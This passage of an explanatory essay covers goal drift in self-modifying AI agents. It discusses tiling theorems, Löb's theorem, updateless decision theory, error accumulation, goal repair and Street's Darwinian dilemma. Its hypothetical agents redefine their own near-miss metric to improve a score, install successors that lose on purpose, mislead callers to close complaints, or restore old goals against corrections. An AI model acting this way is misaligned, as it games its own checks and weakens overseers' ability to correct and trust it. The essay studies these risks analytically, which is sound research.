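
Giving an agent more trust in its successors can cause the opposite problem, the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose the engineers want the junction agent to test a spare signal once, on any day. The agent leaves the test for tomorrow because it trusts tomorrow's version to make sure it gets done. Every later version reasons the same way, so the signal is never tested, even though each version wanted it tested and none changed its goal. A satisfactory account of trust has to let an agent approve successors without allowing this endless delay.

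### Beliefs that fall short of proof

Few real decisions rest on proof, so researchers have also looked for results about agents that use probabilities. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. But Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, point out that he did not prove that any such agent tiles.

An agent that reasons about its own calculations needs probabilities for mathematical statements too, including those about what a program will output. The standard argument for obeying the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. That argument assumes that the bookmaker knows exactly as much as the bettor, so it is hard to apply to mathematics, where a bookmaker who calculates faster can always find something the bettor has not yet worked out. In 2016, Scott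 Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a weaker standard called *logical induction*, which requires only that the agent's beliefs not be easy to exploit, given how complicated the betting strategy is and how much computation it requires. Beliefs that meet this standard have several useful properties, some of which concern an agent's reasoning about itself.

Demski and colleagues explain why this does not yet give a trustworthy self-modifying agent. The early beliefs of a logical inductor can be almost anything, because it has not had time to compute much. At any moment it assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences, and a sentence that lists all its beliefs is much longer than any of these. So an agent that chooses its actions by considering every belief state it might be in has no probabilities for those states. In earlier work, Demski and Martín Soto added conditions that allowed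 such an agent to exist, but the result was not very good and they proved no tiling theorem for it.

### What *Understanding Trust* proves

The theorems in *Understanding Trust* ignore the time and computing power that calculation takes. They concern *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in.

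Counterfactual mugging shows why this matters for self-modification. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. An ordinary agent that sees heads will refuse, because paying now only loses money. But before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45 on average. The ordinary agent therefore has a reason to rewrite its decision rule before the toss, even though its goal is still to have more money. A UDT agent would pay without any rewrite, so it gains nothing by modifying itself.

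Demski and colleagues consider two versions of UDT. UDT 1.1 chooses a complete policy π, which specifies an action for every possible observation. For any policy that includes self-modification, they define an *effective policy*, eff(π), which produces the same outward behaviour without it. If the junction agent plans to rewrite itself in the evening so that it will favour freight trains at night, the effective policy is to favour freight trains at night. Their assumption of *policy fairness* is that only outward behaviour affects how well the agent does:

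if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then π₁ and π₂ have the same expected utility.

Theorem 1 states that, under policy fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification, because the effective policy is always available and exactly as good.

The fairness assumption excludes environments that reward agents for being written in a particular programming language. It also excludes some of Bostrom's exceptions to goal preservation. If a partner rewards an agent for visibly wanting to keep promises, and not only for what it will do, the reward depends on something other than behaviour. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because an environment could otherwise punish agents for not modifying themselves.

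Demski and colleagues do not find Theorem 1 very satisfying, because its agent chooses everything at once. This means that no earlier decision-maker has to trust a later one. It is also unrealistic, since no powerful agent could plan its whole life in one calculation.

An agent using UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time without knowing what it will choose elsewhere, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or green button on two occasions, and its memory of the first choice is erased in between. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a probability *p* that its other choice is green, pressing green is worth $10*p* and pressing red is worth $5(1 − *p*). It will press red whenever *p* is below one third, even though it would earn more by pressing green both times. The agent therefore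 has a reason to modify itself so that it always presses green.

Theorem 2 therefore adds an assumption of *policy coordination*. If some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then the agent also rates each action in that policy at least as highly as the one it would actually take. UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action under policy fairness and policy coordination. The effective version of its policy contains no self-modifying actions, and fairness makes it as good as the policy itself. Coordination then implies that each action in the effective version is as good as the corresponding original action.

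This proof comes close to assuming its conclusion. Demski and colleagues say that the agent trusts itself only because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". In their Theorem 3, the agent reasons more realistically. It knows that its later choices will follow the UDT 1.0 rule but not which actions the rule will select, as the Vingean principle requires. But the theorem assumes that each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation and cannot force any further modification. It also assumes that the agent estimates the value of its later choice at least as high as if it knew which action it would take. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle.

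They describe all these results as mathematical sketches. They expect better theorems about learning agents to still include some limits on self-modification, because an agent never sees all the consequences of a permanent change to itself and so cannot learn from experience whether such changes are good. They also list conditions that they conjecture would allow a theorem combining UDT with something like logical induction.

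### Refusing, weakening or taking the risk

Löb's theorem concerns what an agent can prove about its successor and does not itself change the successor's goals. The effect on goals depends on how the agent responds. The junction agent can refuse to build anything, so its goal stays the same and the trains keep waiting. It can build a successor with a weaker proof system, which keeps the goal but cannot prove some safe clearances safe. Or its makers can relax its rule and let it build a successor that it has not proved trustworthy. Only this last option makes drift possible, though an unproved copy that happens to be exact will still have the same goal as the original.

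How much risk an agent should take depends on what it stands to gain. Suppose the junction agent gets 100 trains through each day, and a faster successor would get 120 through if it kept the goal. If the agent values a successor with a corrupted goal at zero, it should build the successor when the probability that the goal survives is above 100/120, or about 83 per cent. An agent that cares about its goal can therefore knowingly accept almost a one-in-six chance of losing it. It would demand better odds if it considered the crashes a corrupted successor might cause. The earlier agent accepts the process although it would reject some of the possible results, and any drift comes from whatever goes wrong during construction.

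### The test rejects some improvements too

Suppose a proposed successor has reasoned that collisions matter because people get hurt. If an empty wagon were running away toward a crowded platform, the successor would divert it into another empty wagon. The engineers might well prefer this goal on reflection, and the agent might too if it could reflect. But the agent cannot approve the successor, because it tests whether a collision could follow, and one could. A successor that had come to like collisions through a copying error would fail for the same reason.

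The test allows some changes of goal. Another successor might have the goal of preventing collisions and also keeping trains away from people working on the track. Every clearance that satisfied this goal would also satisfy the old one, as Richardson requires of a specification. If the agent could get past the Löbian obstacle, it could approve this successor. So an agent that judges successors by its present goal can accept a more demanding version of that goal, but it can't accept a correction that permits something the goal wrongly forbids.

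The theorems in *Understanding Trust* have the same limitation, since the agent uses the same utility function at every step to judge all its later choices. Demski and colleagues also hope to apply their notion of trust to people. An AI would trust its operators if it had no wish to interfere when they modified it or shut it down, and the operators could then correct its goal from outside. However, the researchers say that tiling theorems are still far from offering significant practical advice about this.

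### Systems that edit their own evaluators

All these agents judge a change by something the change doesn't alter. *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) considers systems that can also alter the tests they use to recognize and evaluate their own features. Perrier mainly examines whether the later system still counts as the same system, but any claim that a system has kept its values also depends on the answer.

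Suppose the junction agent monitors its own safety by counting near misses, which it defines as two trains coming within 200 metres of each other. Last week there were three, at 80, 150 and 190 metres. The agent then changes the definition to 100 metres. If it writes its report before the change and carries it forward, the report shows three near misses. If it writes the report after the change, the report shows one, even though the trains ran in exactly the same way.

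Perrier represents the update as an operator U, the tests as D, and the self-description built from those tests as R. The *commutator* [U, D] = UD − DU is zero when the order of the two operations makes no difference. Perrier proves that

[U, R] = A₁[U, D]B₁ + A₂[U, D]B₂ + …,

where the A and B terms depend on how the system builds its self-description from the tests. When an update changes the tests, the self-description will therefore usually depend on the order too. The exceptions are cases in which the terms happen to cancel or vanish. The result does not cover systems that identify their features by something other than these tests, or updates that leave the tests alone.

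Perrier compares this situation to the liar paradox, in which "this sentence is false" undermines its own evaluation. The comparison seems loose. In Perrier's treatment of the liar, the contradiction arises when a commutator is zero, but the theorem about self-editing systems concerns a nonzero one. The agent's two reports also don't contradict each other, since they use different definitions of a near miss.

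The more useful conclusion is that such a system has no guaranteed fixed standard of its own for judging whether it has stayed the same. Perrier sees two possibilities. Either the system's updates cannot change some of its standards, in which case it does not fully control its own modification, or they can change all of them. Perrier thinks the second would hold for a superintelligence, because maximal adaptivity leaves no component permanently fixed. Omohundro's argument for goal preservation, however, suggests that an agent able to edit its standards would often choose not to.

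An outside record solves part of the problem. If the engineers keep the measured distances in a file that the agent cannot alter, they can recount last week's near misses under either definition. They would still have to find out why the definition changed, because the distances would be the same whether the agent had learned that new brakes make 150 metres a safe distance or had found that a narrower definition improves its score.

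## A near-perfect agent whose errors accumulate

The junction agent may knowingly risk building a bad successor when the expected gain is large enough. An agent can also end up with a bad successor through small mistakes in its choices. In the formal model used for the chess agent, a perfect agent that foresees how it will behave after rewriting itself loses nothing, as measured by its original goal. Using the same model, *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines how much an almost perfect agent can lose through such mistakes.

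### What a small mistake can cost

Tětek and colleagues call an agent an *ε-optimizer* in a given situation if the expected total score of the action it chooses is within a small number ε of the best available. As before, γ discounts later scores, and each action includes the choice of the next policy. A small mistake could therefore be a slightly weak move, or a strong move combined with a slightly bad choice of next policy.

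Their Theorem 7 assumes only that the agent's first choice meets this standard. Suppose that at step *t* someone could restore the agent's original policy. The loss at step *t* is the amount by which this would raise the total the agent can expect from then on. Averaged over what the agent might observe by that time, the loss is at most

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

The first term of the bound comes from discounting. The agent discounts a loss of δ at step *t* once for each step after the first, so the loss counts as only γ^(t−1)δ at step 1. The first choice loses at most ε, so γ^(t−1)δ ≤ ε, and dividing by γ^(t−1) gives the term. The second term applies because no agent can lose more than the highest total it could have gained.

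With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the ceiling is 10 and the bound grows as follows:

| Step | Largest possible average loss from that step on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 15 | 0.04 |
| 30 | 0.21 |
| 45 | 1.0 |
| 60 | 5.0 |
| 67 | 10 |

The chess club's agent, which wins every game it tries to win against juniors, could reach this worst case. For the first 66 games, each policy plays to win and installs the next. The policy for game 67 loses on purpose, and so do all its successors. From then on the agent gives up everything it could have won, which is worth 10 at game 67. But discounted back to the first game, that loss is only 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.0096, which is within the permitted 0.01. Tětek and colleagues use a construction of this form to show that their bound is nearly exact.

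In this example, the agent makes one tolerable choice at the start, and discounting hides how large the later loss will be. A program that never changed could fail later in the same way. Self-modification matters because it removes the usual reason for assuming that an agent's later choices will be as accurate as its first. If every version chose within ε of the best total available at its own step, the loss could never exceed ε. Tětek and colleagues suggest that value drift can happen even if the error is bounded at every step, but this is true only if the bound applies to later errors after they are discounted back to the start.

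A more accurate first choice doesn't delay the worst case for long. With ε reduced to 0.001, the bound reaches its ceiling at step 89 instead of step 67. A more patient agent gets a longer delay. With γ = 0.99 and the original ε, the bound doesn't reach its higher ceiling of 100 until step 918.

Anyone who cares only about the discounted total need not worry, because it falls by at most ε. But designers might add discounting only because planning for the distant future takes too much computation. They would still care about game 67 as much as game 1, so an error that barely lowers the discounted total could be a disaster for them.

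### A perfect agent with a slightly wrong goal

Tětek and colleagues compare this with an agent that optimizes perfectly but has a utility function that differs from the correct one by at most ε in any situation. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, it misjudges the total value of any policy by at most 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. It might overrate the policy it chooses by that much and underrate the best policy by the same amount. Its loss is therefore at most

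2ε/(1 − γ) = 0.2.

Suppose an instructive game is really worth 1 and a dull one 0.98, but the agent scores both at 0.99. It may play dull games forever, losing 0.02 each time and 0.2 in total after discounting. The loss doesn't grow, because every version perfectly optimizes the same slightly wrong function and so installs successors that do the same. The ε-optimizer's worst-case loss starts much smaller but passes 0.2 at step 30.

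If the agent has wrong beliefs, but its probabilities for what it will observe next are never off by more than one percentage point, the bound on its loss is about 1.65. This bound is larger, but it also does not increase with time. Nor does the loss increase with time if a perfect optimizer discounts the future too steeply.

However, the bound of 0.2 holds only if the utility function is nearly right in *every* situation. A function that rewards the agent for a message that it has won may be right about ordinary games but completely wrong about a game in which the agent forges the message. Then ε is 1, and the theorem allows a loss of up to 20, which is no restriction because the agent has only 10 to lose. Many of the goals that worry AI safety researchers are wrong in this way.

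### Why these are not forecasts

Tětek and colleagues stress that their bounds describe the worst case, so such an agent may perform better. They also assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and that no human can correct it. The chess agent reaches the worst case only by installing successors that work perfectly for 66 games and then fail completely, and nothing in the model makes that choice likely.

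They use lost value as a stand-in for misalignment, so a successor that no longer wants to win and one that has forgotten how to play would count as equally misaligned, even though only the first has a different goal.

The averaging in Theorem 7 can also hide a rare disaster. In a variant of an example in the paper, a fire alarm has a one-in-a-thousand chance of interrupting the first game, and the agent installs a policy that will lose every later game if it does. Those later games are together worth 9 at the start, so the expected loss is only 0.009.

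Tětek and colleagues propose studying agents whose errors vary at random and are usually small. They also ask whether an agent that knew how fallible it was would be more reluctant to modify itself. That seems likely, but they point out that its reasoning about its own fallibility would be prone to the same errors.

### Which way undirected errors go

The theorem limits the size of a loss but does not give the direction in which goals change. A model from biology gives some idea of what random errors would do. In 1930, the statistician Ronald Fisher compared an organism to a microscope that is slightly out of focus. A tiny random turn of one knob is about as likely to improve the image as to blur it, but a large turn will almost certainly make it worse. The more knobs the microscope has, the less likely a random adjustment is to help. Goals may not have this kind of geometry, so the comparison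 is only an illustration.

Suppose the chess agent's goal now consists of weights on *n* independent features of a good practice game, such as its difficulty and how many chances the junior gets to attack. Each set of weights is a point in a space with *n* dimensions. The target is the set that the agent would settle on after idealization. Its present goal lies at distance *d* from the target, and a copying error moves it a distance *r* in a random direction. If θ is the angle between that direction and the direction of the target, then

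(new distance)² = d² + r² − 2dr cos θ.

The error brings the goal closer only if cos θ is greater than r/2d. In a space with many dimensions, most random directions are nearly at right angles to any given direction. The value of cos θ then roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n, so the probability of moving closer is about

1 − Φ(r√n/2d),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the error is a fifth of the distance to the target, this probability is 31 per cent for 25 features, 16 per cent for 100 and 2 per cent for 400.

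Random movements toward and away from the target cancel out on average, so each error adds r² to the average squared distance, however many features there are. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* gives an equivalent result, that a trait equal to minus half the squared distance falls on average by half the squared length of the step. After a hundred independent errors, each a fifth of the original distance, the goal would typically be about 2.2 times as far from the target as when it started.

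An agent whose goal is exactly right can only get worse. If its goal is nearly right, at a small distance d from the target, any error longer than 2d takes it further away. This holds whether the target is the agent's reflective values or the coach's, because the errors don't depend on either. Undirected drift therefore tends to take a goal further from both targets, even though it isn't biased against either.

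### What would change the result

With only one feature, half of all errors shorter than 2d would bring the goal closer, and the normal approximation would not apply. Having many features matters less if errors affect only the features that are wrong. *The distribution of fitness effects of nonsynonymous mutations varies phylogenetically across animals* describes a version of Fisher's model in which each mutation affects only some dimensions. If the agent had 400 features but both its mistakes and its copying errors were confined to the same 25, the probability of moving closer would rise from 2 to 31 per cent. If its mistakes were spread evenly over all 400, restricting each copying error to 25 features would leave the probability at 2 per cent.

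Correlated errors could move the goal much farther than independent ones. If a fault always increases the same weight, its effects add up instead of partly cancelling. A hundred such errors, each a fifth of the original distance, would move the goal 20 times that distance, while independent errors would typically move it about twice that distance. The goal might at first get closer to the target, but would overshoot if it kept moving. Deliberate changes also have a direction, though that need not make them more successful. In one comparison, *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) found that edits to a coding agent aimed at a goal its designers had named raised its test scores no more than edits based on the agent's own diagnosis.

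A forecast would also require knowing how often errors of each size occur. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* points out that Fisher considered only mutations of a given size. Distance from the optimum also does not necessarily measure harm. *Fisher's Geometric Model as a Tool to Study Speciation* discusses versions in which fitness stays high over a wide area around the optimum and then falls steeply. Similarly, a junior might learn just as much from games chosen with slightly wrong weights, so the agent could drift for a long time before anyone noticed.

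### Random changes that the agent accepts on reflection

The result also changes if the agent examines each random change and keeps only those it would endorse on reflection. This is the best case for drift as a source of improvement, because an accident may introduce a goal that the agent would never have thought of. Suppose a copying error makes the agent give weight to how often a junior laughs during a game. After examining the change, the agent may conclude that enjoyment is part of a good game.

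With 100 features and changes one-fifth as large as the distance to the target, a perfect judge would reject about five proposals for each one it accepted. Each accepted change would bring the goal about 1 per cent closer to the target. If the changes stayed the same size, progress would slow, because only about 2 per cent of proposals would be improvements once the distance had halved. Similarly, according to *The inclusive fitness controversy*, Orr showed that the mutations that become established are typically larger when an organism is far from the optimum and smaller as it gets closer. An agent using random changes to improve its goal would have to make them smaller as the goal approached the target.

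No real judge is perfect. Suppose the agent accepts 90 per cent of the changes that bring its goal closer and wrongly accepts 10 per cent of those that take it further away:

| Features | Accepted changes that bring the goal closer | Average movement with this judge |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 80% | Toward the target |
| 100 | 63% | Away from it |
| 400 | 17% | Away from it |

With 400 features, so few proposals are improvements that most accepted changes are mistakes. With 100 features, most accepted changes are improvements, but the goal still gets worse on average because the harmful changes are larger. These figures are for an agent that is equally likely to miss large and small mistakes, and one that caught large mistakes more reliably would do better. But an agent that judges changes well enough to maintain a simple goal may still make too many mistakes to maintain a complicated one.

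This kind of filter cannot help an agent that can judge only by its present goal, such as one whose only goal is more volumes.

### Is an accepted accident still drift?

Whether the change is drift depends on why the agent adopts it. The change is a reasoned revision if the agent notices the new weight on laughter before acting on it, considers whether enjoyment matters, and adopts the weight because it concludes that enjoyment does matter. This is true even though the idea came from an accident. A person may likewise change her mind about a career because of a remark she overheard on a train.

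If the new weight instead takes effect first and the altered agent then approves of it, that approval alone proves as little as a brainwashed agent's. The approval could still be a reason to keep the goal if the error left the agent's other standards intact and those standards support the goal. But an error that changed the goal might also have changed how the agent evaluates goals, so it is safer for the unaltered version to examine the proposed goal before it takes effect.

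The change is still drift if the agent keeps the new weight only because a sponsor pays for amusing games. A filter could also keep whichever goals survive or spread, without anyone considering whether they are worth valuing. The results would then depend on what helps goals survive, which may have little to do with reflective values.

### Repair between changes

An agent could instead try to undo errors after they happen. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) proposes giving an AI *metagoals*, which are goals about how its goals should change. Some of these rely on the *contraction mapping theorem*. In simplified form, if a modification reduces the distance between any two possible states of the system by at least some fixed percentage, then repeating it always leads to the same final state. A system with this kind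 of metagoal would move back toward a stable set of goals. Other metagoals in the paper let the goals keep changing at a moderate pace. Goertzel only sketches the proofs.

In July 2026, Goertzel's *Goals That Grow Back* extended the idea to damage that a system undergoes, as well as changes it chooses. Goertzel distinguishes a goal that a system *stores*, as a sentence in a prompt, from one that it *possesses*. If someone deletes the sentence, a system that possesses the goal will regenerate a roughly equivalent goal from its memories and habits, and that goal will again control what the system does. He compares this to a person's honesty, which shows in what she notices and remembers and is not a sentence stored in her head.

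His condition for bounded drift is that repair between changes brings the system back further than the next round of changes and damage pushes it away. If this holds, the total drift stays below a fixed limit, however many changes there are. Otherwise the goal can disappear in a finite number of steps, even though each step looks harmless.

Suppose each round of changes and damage adds 1 to the distance between the agent's present goal and its original one, and repair then removes a fifth of the total distance. Starting from zero, the distance after repair approaches 4 but never exceeds it, because 0.8 × (4 + 1) = 4. If repair can instead remove only 0.9 per round, whatever the distance, each round leaves the goal 0.1 further away, and after a thousand rounds the distance is 100.

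Goertzel concludes that individual changes need not bring the system closer to its goals, provided that each is small enough and repair has enough time to work. In the calculation, with two rounds of repair between changes, each change could be 2.25 times as large without raising the ceiling of 4. He also warns that an adversary could weaken a goal without altering it directly, by depriving the repair process of computing resources. If repair removed only a twentieth of the distance each round instead of a fifth, the ceiling would rise from 4 to 19.

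The post leaves the theorems and proofs to a longer technical paper, which Goertzel developed in extended dialogue with Anthropic's Claude. The proofs need independent checking, but the main question is whether real systems satisfy their conditions. The ceiling holds only if repair still works after damage and small damage has only small effects. A single flipped sign had an enormous effect on the library agent, whose copy had no repair process.

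In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, Goertzel proposes testing this on OmegaClaw agents, which he describes as language models combined with knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts) and not yet an AGI. Researchers would copy an agent into an isolated environment, delete the statement of its goal or some of the memories behind it, and measure whether and how quickly the goal returned. They would then predict how well the agent would recover from kinds of damage they had not yet tested. Goertzel had not yet run these experiments when he published the post, so his view that OmegaClaw agents can already possess goals rests on how their memory works rather than on measured recovery.

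### Keeping a goal and having a good one

Even if the experiments succeed, they will show that a goal persists, not that it is worth having. Goertzel himself asks whether persistence is the same as goodness or "just stubbornness". A reader of his post objects that his measure records how far a system has moved from its present goal, but not whether the movement was damage or a justified revision. A system that repaired itself well could treat a correction as damage and restore the old goal. Another reader points out that a system with many values and limited computing power may harm some of those values by repairing others.

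Suppose that the original goal is 10 units from the agent's reflective values, on the scale used to measure drift, and that repair keeps drift below 4 units. The agent will then always be more than 6 units from those values. Without repair, it might drift further away, but it could also accept a correction that brought it all the way to them. If the original goal were only 1 unit from the agent's reflective values, the same repair process would keep the agent within 5 units of them, which is valuable protection against random errors.

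Goertzel wants goals to be able to change. In his design, the system checks before each deliberate change whether its repair process can cope with the disruption. This check limits the size of a change but does not test the reasons for it. The metagoals that allow moderate change have the same limitation, since a goal can move slowly in a bad direction. Slow change does give the agent and its makers more time to notice a mistake.

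To allow reasoned revision, the agent would have to update the repair process whenever it adopted a new goal for good reasons. It would then need to decide which reasons were good enough, and it could make the same errors there as in its other choices. A repair process would probably have saved the library agent's texts from the flipped sign. But it might also have returned the agent to guarding duplicate timetables, unless the agent had updated the process after its earlier change of mind.

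## Human values shaped by natural and cultural selection

Humans' distant ancestors had no process for examining or repairing their values before passing them on. Natural selection favoured tendencies that left more descendants, and customs spread by imitation, trade and conquest. These processes produced some people who jump into rivers to save strangers, admit errors that worked in their favour, and turn down money because the split was unfair. Most people who think carefully about these values keep them. Human history therefore looks like the best evidence that goals can improve without anyone reasoning about them, since neither selection nor conquest was directed towards kindness, truth or fairness.

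A population's values can change without anyone changing their mind, if people with the old values have fewer children or pupils. Insofar as selection caused changes in human values, those changes were drift. But people also argued about slavery and the treatment of prisoners, so some of the change was reasoned revision.

### What selection does to an average

Around 1970 George Price, working in London, found an equation that separates the effect of selection on a population's average from every other effect. Each variant in the population has some amount *z* of a trait and leaves *w* copies. With z̄ and w̄ as the averages, the change in the average from one generation to the next is

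Δz̄ = cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

The *selection term*, cov(w, z)/w̄, is positive when variants with more of the trait leave more copies, and negative when they leave fewer. The *transmission term*, E(wΔz)/w̄, is the average change in the trait from a variant to its copies, weighted by the number of copies each variant leaves.

Suppose a telephone company runs four variants of a software agent that handles complaints. Let *z* measure, from 0 to 1, how close a variant's goals are to its makers' reflective values. Every month the company replaces the agents with exact copies, making more copies of the variants that did best. It could judge them by either the number of complaints closed or the number of customers who say three months later that their problem was solved. The variant with *z* = 0.3 closes complaints fastest, because it tells callers that nothing more can be done.

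| Variant's *z* | Copies if the company rewards complaints closed | Copies if it rewards problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 1 |
| New average (from 0.6) | 0.525 | 0.675 |

Under the rule that rewards closed complaints, the average of *wz* is (0.9 + 1.4 + 1.0 + 0.9)/4 = 1.05. The covariance is 1.05 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.15, and dividing by the average number of copies, which is 2, gives −0.075. The copies are exact, so the transmission term is zero. Under the other rule, the covariance is positive. If the company kept to one rule and the variants kept the same copying rates, the average of *z* after five months would be 0.36 under the first rule and 0.84 under the second.

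Selection therefore has a direction, unlike the errors of a near-perfect agent. What the environment rewards determines whether selection moves toward reflective values or away from them. Without new variants, though, it can't move the average below the worst existing variant or above the best.

The transmission term captures the effect of reflection. If every new copy thought about its goals and moved 0.1 closer to its makers' reflective values, the average would rise to 0.625 even while the company rewarded closed complaints. If only copies of the two best variants did this, the average would fall to 0.5625, because those copies make up only three of the eight. Reflection can do little to raise a population's average if the agents that reflect leave few successors.

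The equation is true of any population by arithmetic, so it can't predict the sign of the covariance. Predicting the sign for human values requires knowing what helped people's ancestors reproduce and whether it had anything to do with what is worth valuing.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that *realism* about value, a widely held view, has no good account of that connection. Realism, as she defines it, holds that some facts about what is good, or what people have reason to do, are independent of all their evaluative attitudes, including those they would have after reflection.

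Street's premise is that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what human beings value. Nearly everyone thinks that the survival of their children matters, that they owe more to those children than to strangers, and that a favour deserves a favour in return. A creature that made the opposite judgements would run off cliffs and attack its own young. Street claims that selection acted on simpler tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's pull toward helping another that has groomed it, and that these later shaped what people judged on reflection. She does not claim that people inherit full judgements through their genes. If humans had evolved more as lions did, men might feel that circumstances sometimes called for killing other men's infants, and their considered morality would probably differ too. She calls the evolutionary details speculative and says her argument depends on their being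 roughly right.

A realist has to say whether selection pushed people's judgements toward the independent evaluative truths. If it did not, Street argues, any match between the judgements and those truths would be luck, so most of the judgements are probably wrong. The realist may answer that people can correct their judgements through reflection. Street replies that people can test an evaluative judgement only against other evaluative judgements and the non-evaluative facts. If selection distorted all the evaluative judgements they started with, the ones they use to correct the others are distorted too.

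If the realist says instead that selection did push toward the truth, the usual explanation is that ancestors who could recognize reasons left more descendants than those who could not. Street treats this *tracking account* as a scientific hypothesis and offers a better one. On her *adaptive link account*, the judgement that one should repay help works like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot surface. It links a situation to a response that tended to help ancestors reproduce, whether or not the judgement is true. This account is simpler, because it needs no independent truths about value. It also makes clear why the judgement was useful, which the tracking account does not. A creature that fails to notice a predator may be eaten, but it is unclear how failing to notice a truth about value would harm anyone. The adaptive link account also explains why people tend to favour their own group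 over outsiders, a tendency that few realists would call a perception of the truth.

### Replies to the dilemma

*Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga, 2015) defends the tracking account and argues that the three main objections to it fail. According to *Reason monolithism* (2023), T. M. Scanlon's realism succeeds without a tracking relation and so avoids Street's version of the dilemma, but it faces another version.

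*Third-factor accounts* explain the match between our values and the truth about what is good by something connected to both. David Enoch's well-known version supposes that survival is usually good. Selection favours creatures that survive, and so it favours creatures that judge survival to be good. Their judgements then tend to be true, even though the truth about what is good never affected selection.

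The account is consistent, but it assumes that survival is good, which selection would have led people to believe whether or not it is true. The lion-like humans could defend their infanticide in the same way, by assuming that the triumph of one's own bloodline is good. Enoch's defenders can answer that people also have to use their eyes to check their eyesight. But people with bad eyesight can also discover the problem by bumping into furniture, and it is much less clear how people could discover that their values are bad, except by checking them against their other values.

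In a 2012 article, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undercuts egoistic values but not universal benevolence. Selection easily explains why people favour themselves and their relatives, but it has trouble explaining the conviction that a stranger's suffering matters as much as one's own. In their view, that conviction comes from reason, which evolved because it helped people solve practical problems, but which people can also use to do higher mathematics and examine their values.

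Street had already considered the idea that our grasp of value is a by-product of another ability. She argues that this grasp would be as specialized as an eye, and nobody believes that eyes arose as an accidental by-product. If it extends a simpler ability to detect value, the realist has to explain where that ability came from. Her argument is less persuasive against Singer's kind of reasoning, which requires little specialized equipment. Anyone who can spot an inconsistency in a set of accounts can spot one in how she treats two people in the same situation. But she also has to judge that no difference between them matters, and she cannot derive that from consistency alone. An egoist can consistently maintain that the difference between herself and everyone else matters a great deal. The by-product reply therefore shows how people could correct some evolved attitudes using others, but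 not that these corrections lead to truths independent of all evolved attitudes.

Over the last few centuries, many societies abolished slavery, stopped torturing suspects in open court and gave women the vote. Michael Huemer argued in 2016 that the best explanation for this shared movement toward liberal values is that people were discovering moral truths. He argued that genes change too slowly to account for it, and that random cultural change would not keep going in the same direction.

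Huemer is right that a consistent direction of change needs an explanation, but trade, wealth or imitation of powerful countries could explain it. The evidence for his view is strongest if the societies changed independently. If two hundred governments copied the same few constitutions, they provide little more evidence than those few constitutions do. A society that abolished slavery after a long internal debate, without foreign naval pressure, would be much better evidence for Huemer than one that abolished it under a treaty.

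### What approval after the change is worth

Street's own solution is to give up realism. She sketches a view on which a judgement about a person's reasons is true if it would survive scrutiny in light of that person's other evaluative judgements. This would explain why selection and value agree. Selection led people to regard broken bones as bad, and that judgement survives scrutiny, so on this view broken bones are bad. People can still be mistaken, for example if their prejudice against outsiders would not survive the same scrutiny.

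She places Railton's full-information theory on this side of the line. On this theory, a long life is part of Ann's good if Ann, fully informed, would want herself to want one. If her attitudes later change so much that she would not want this even with full information, a long life is no longer part of her good. Railton's theory escapes the dilemma because it makes Ann's good depend on her attitudes, but this dependence also makes it harder to judge a process that changes those attitudes. If the process goes deep enough, it changes Ann's reflective values along with her present ones, and she may end up as close to her reflective values as she was before.

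The complaints agents' average score fell from 0.6 to 0.525 because the table measured every variant against the makers' reflective values. The variant that sends callers away might score 0.9 against its own reflective values. If only that variant remained, the company could ask all its agents whether their goals had deteriorated, and they would sincerely say no.

The same problem affects the argument that selection must have tracked good values because people endorse the values they have. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that people would endorse their values if selection had tracked good ones, and a 90 per cent chance if it had not. Their endorsement should then raise a person's confidence that selection tracked good values from 50 per cent to only about 51 per cent. These figures are invented, but the two probabilities should be close because the lion-like humans would probably endorse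 their values too.

Approval would be stronger evidence if people often withheld it, and sometimes they do. Many people disown their own suspicion of foreigners, and most would happily lose their craving for sugar. A value that survives scrutiny that others fail at least fits with the rest of what the person cares about. However, if selection shaped the rest as well, the fit is little evidence that selection tracked anything beyond it.

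It is better to ask whether the earlier agents would have accepted the process. Early hominids could not have considered this question, but people today can. Natural selection worked largely through hunger, disease and the deaths of children, and few parents would choose it to determine their grandchildren's values. People can therefore endorse the values they have from natural selection and still reject it as a way of shaping future values.

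Disapproval by earlier people is not decisive either. A reader commenting on *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, a post on cultural change by the economist Robin Hanson, points out that most people living in 1500 would be horrified to see women voting. Part of their horror would rest on false beliefs about what women could do. The useful comparison is between the new values and what those people would have wanted after idealization, starting from the attitudes they had. Nobody can carry out that idealization, but the history of persuasion gives some clues. When opponents of slavery won over believers by appealing to scripture that both sides accepted, they showed, as conquest does not, that the new view had support in the old values.

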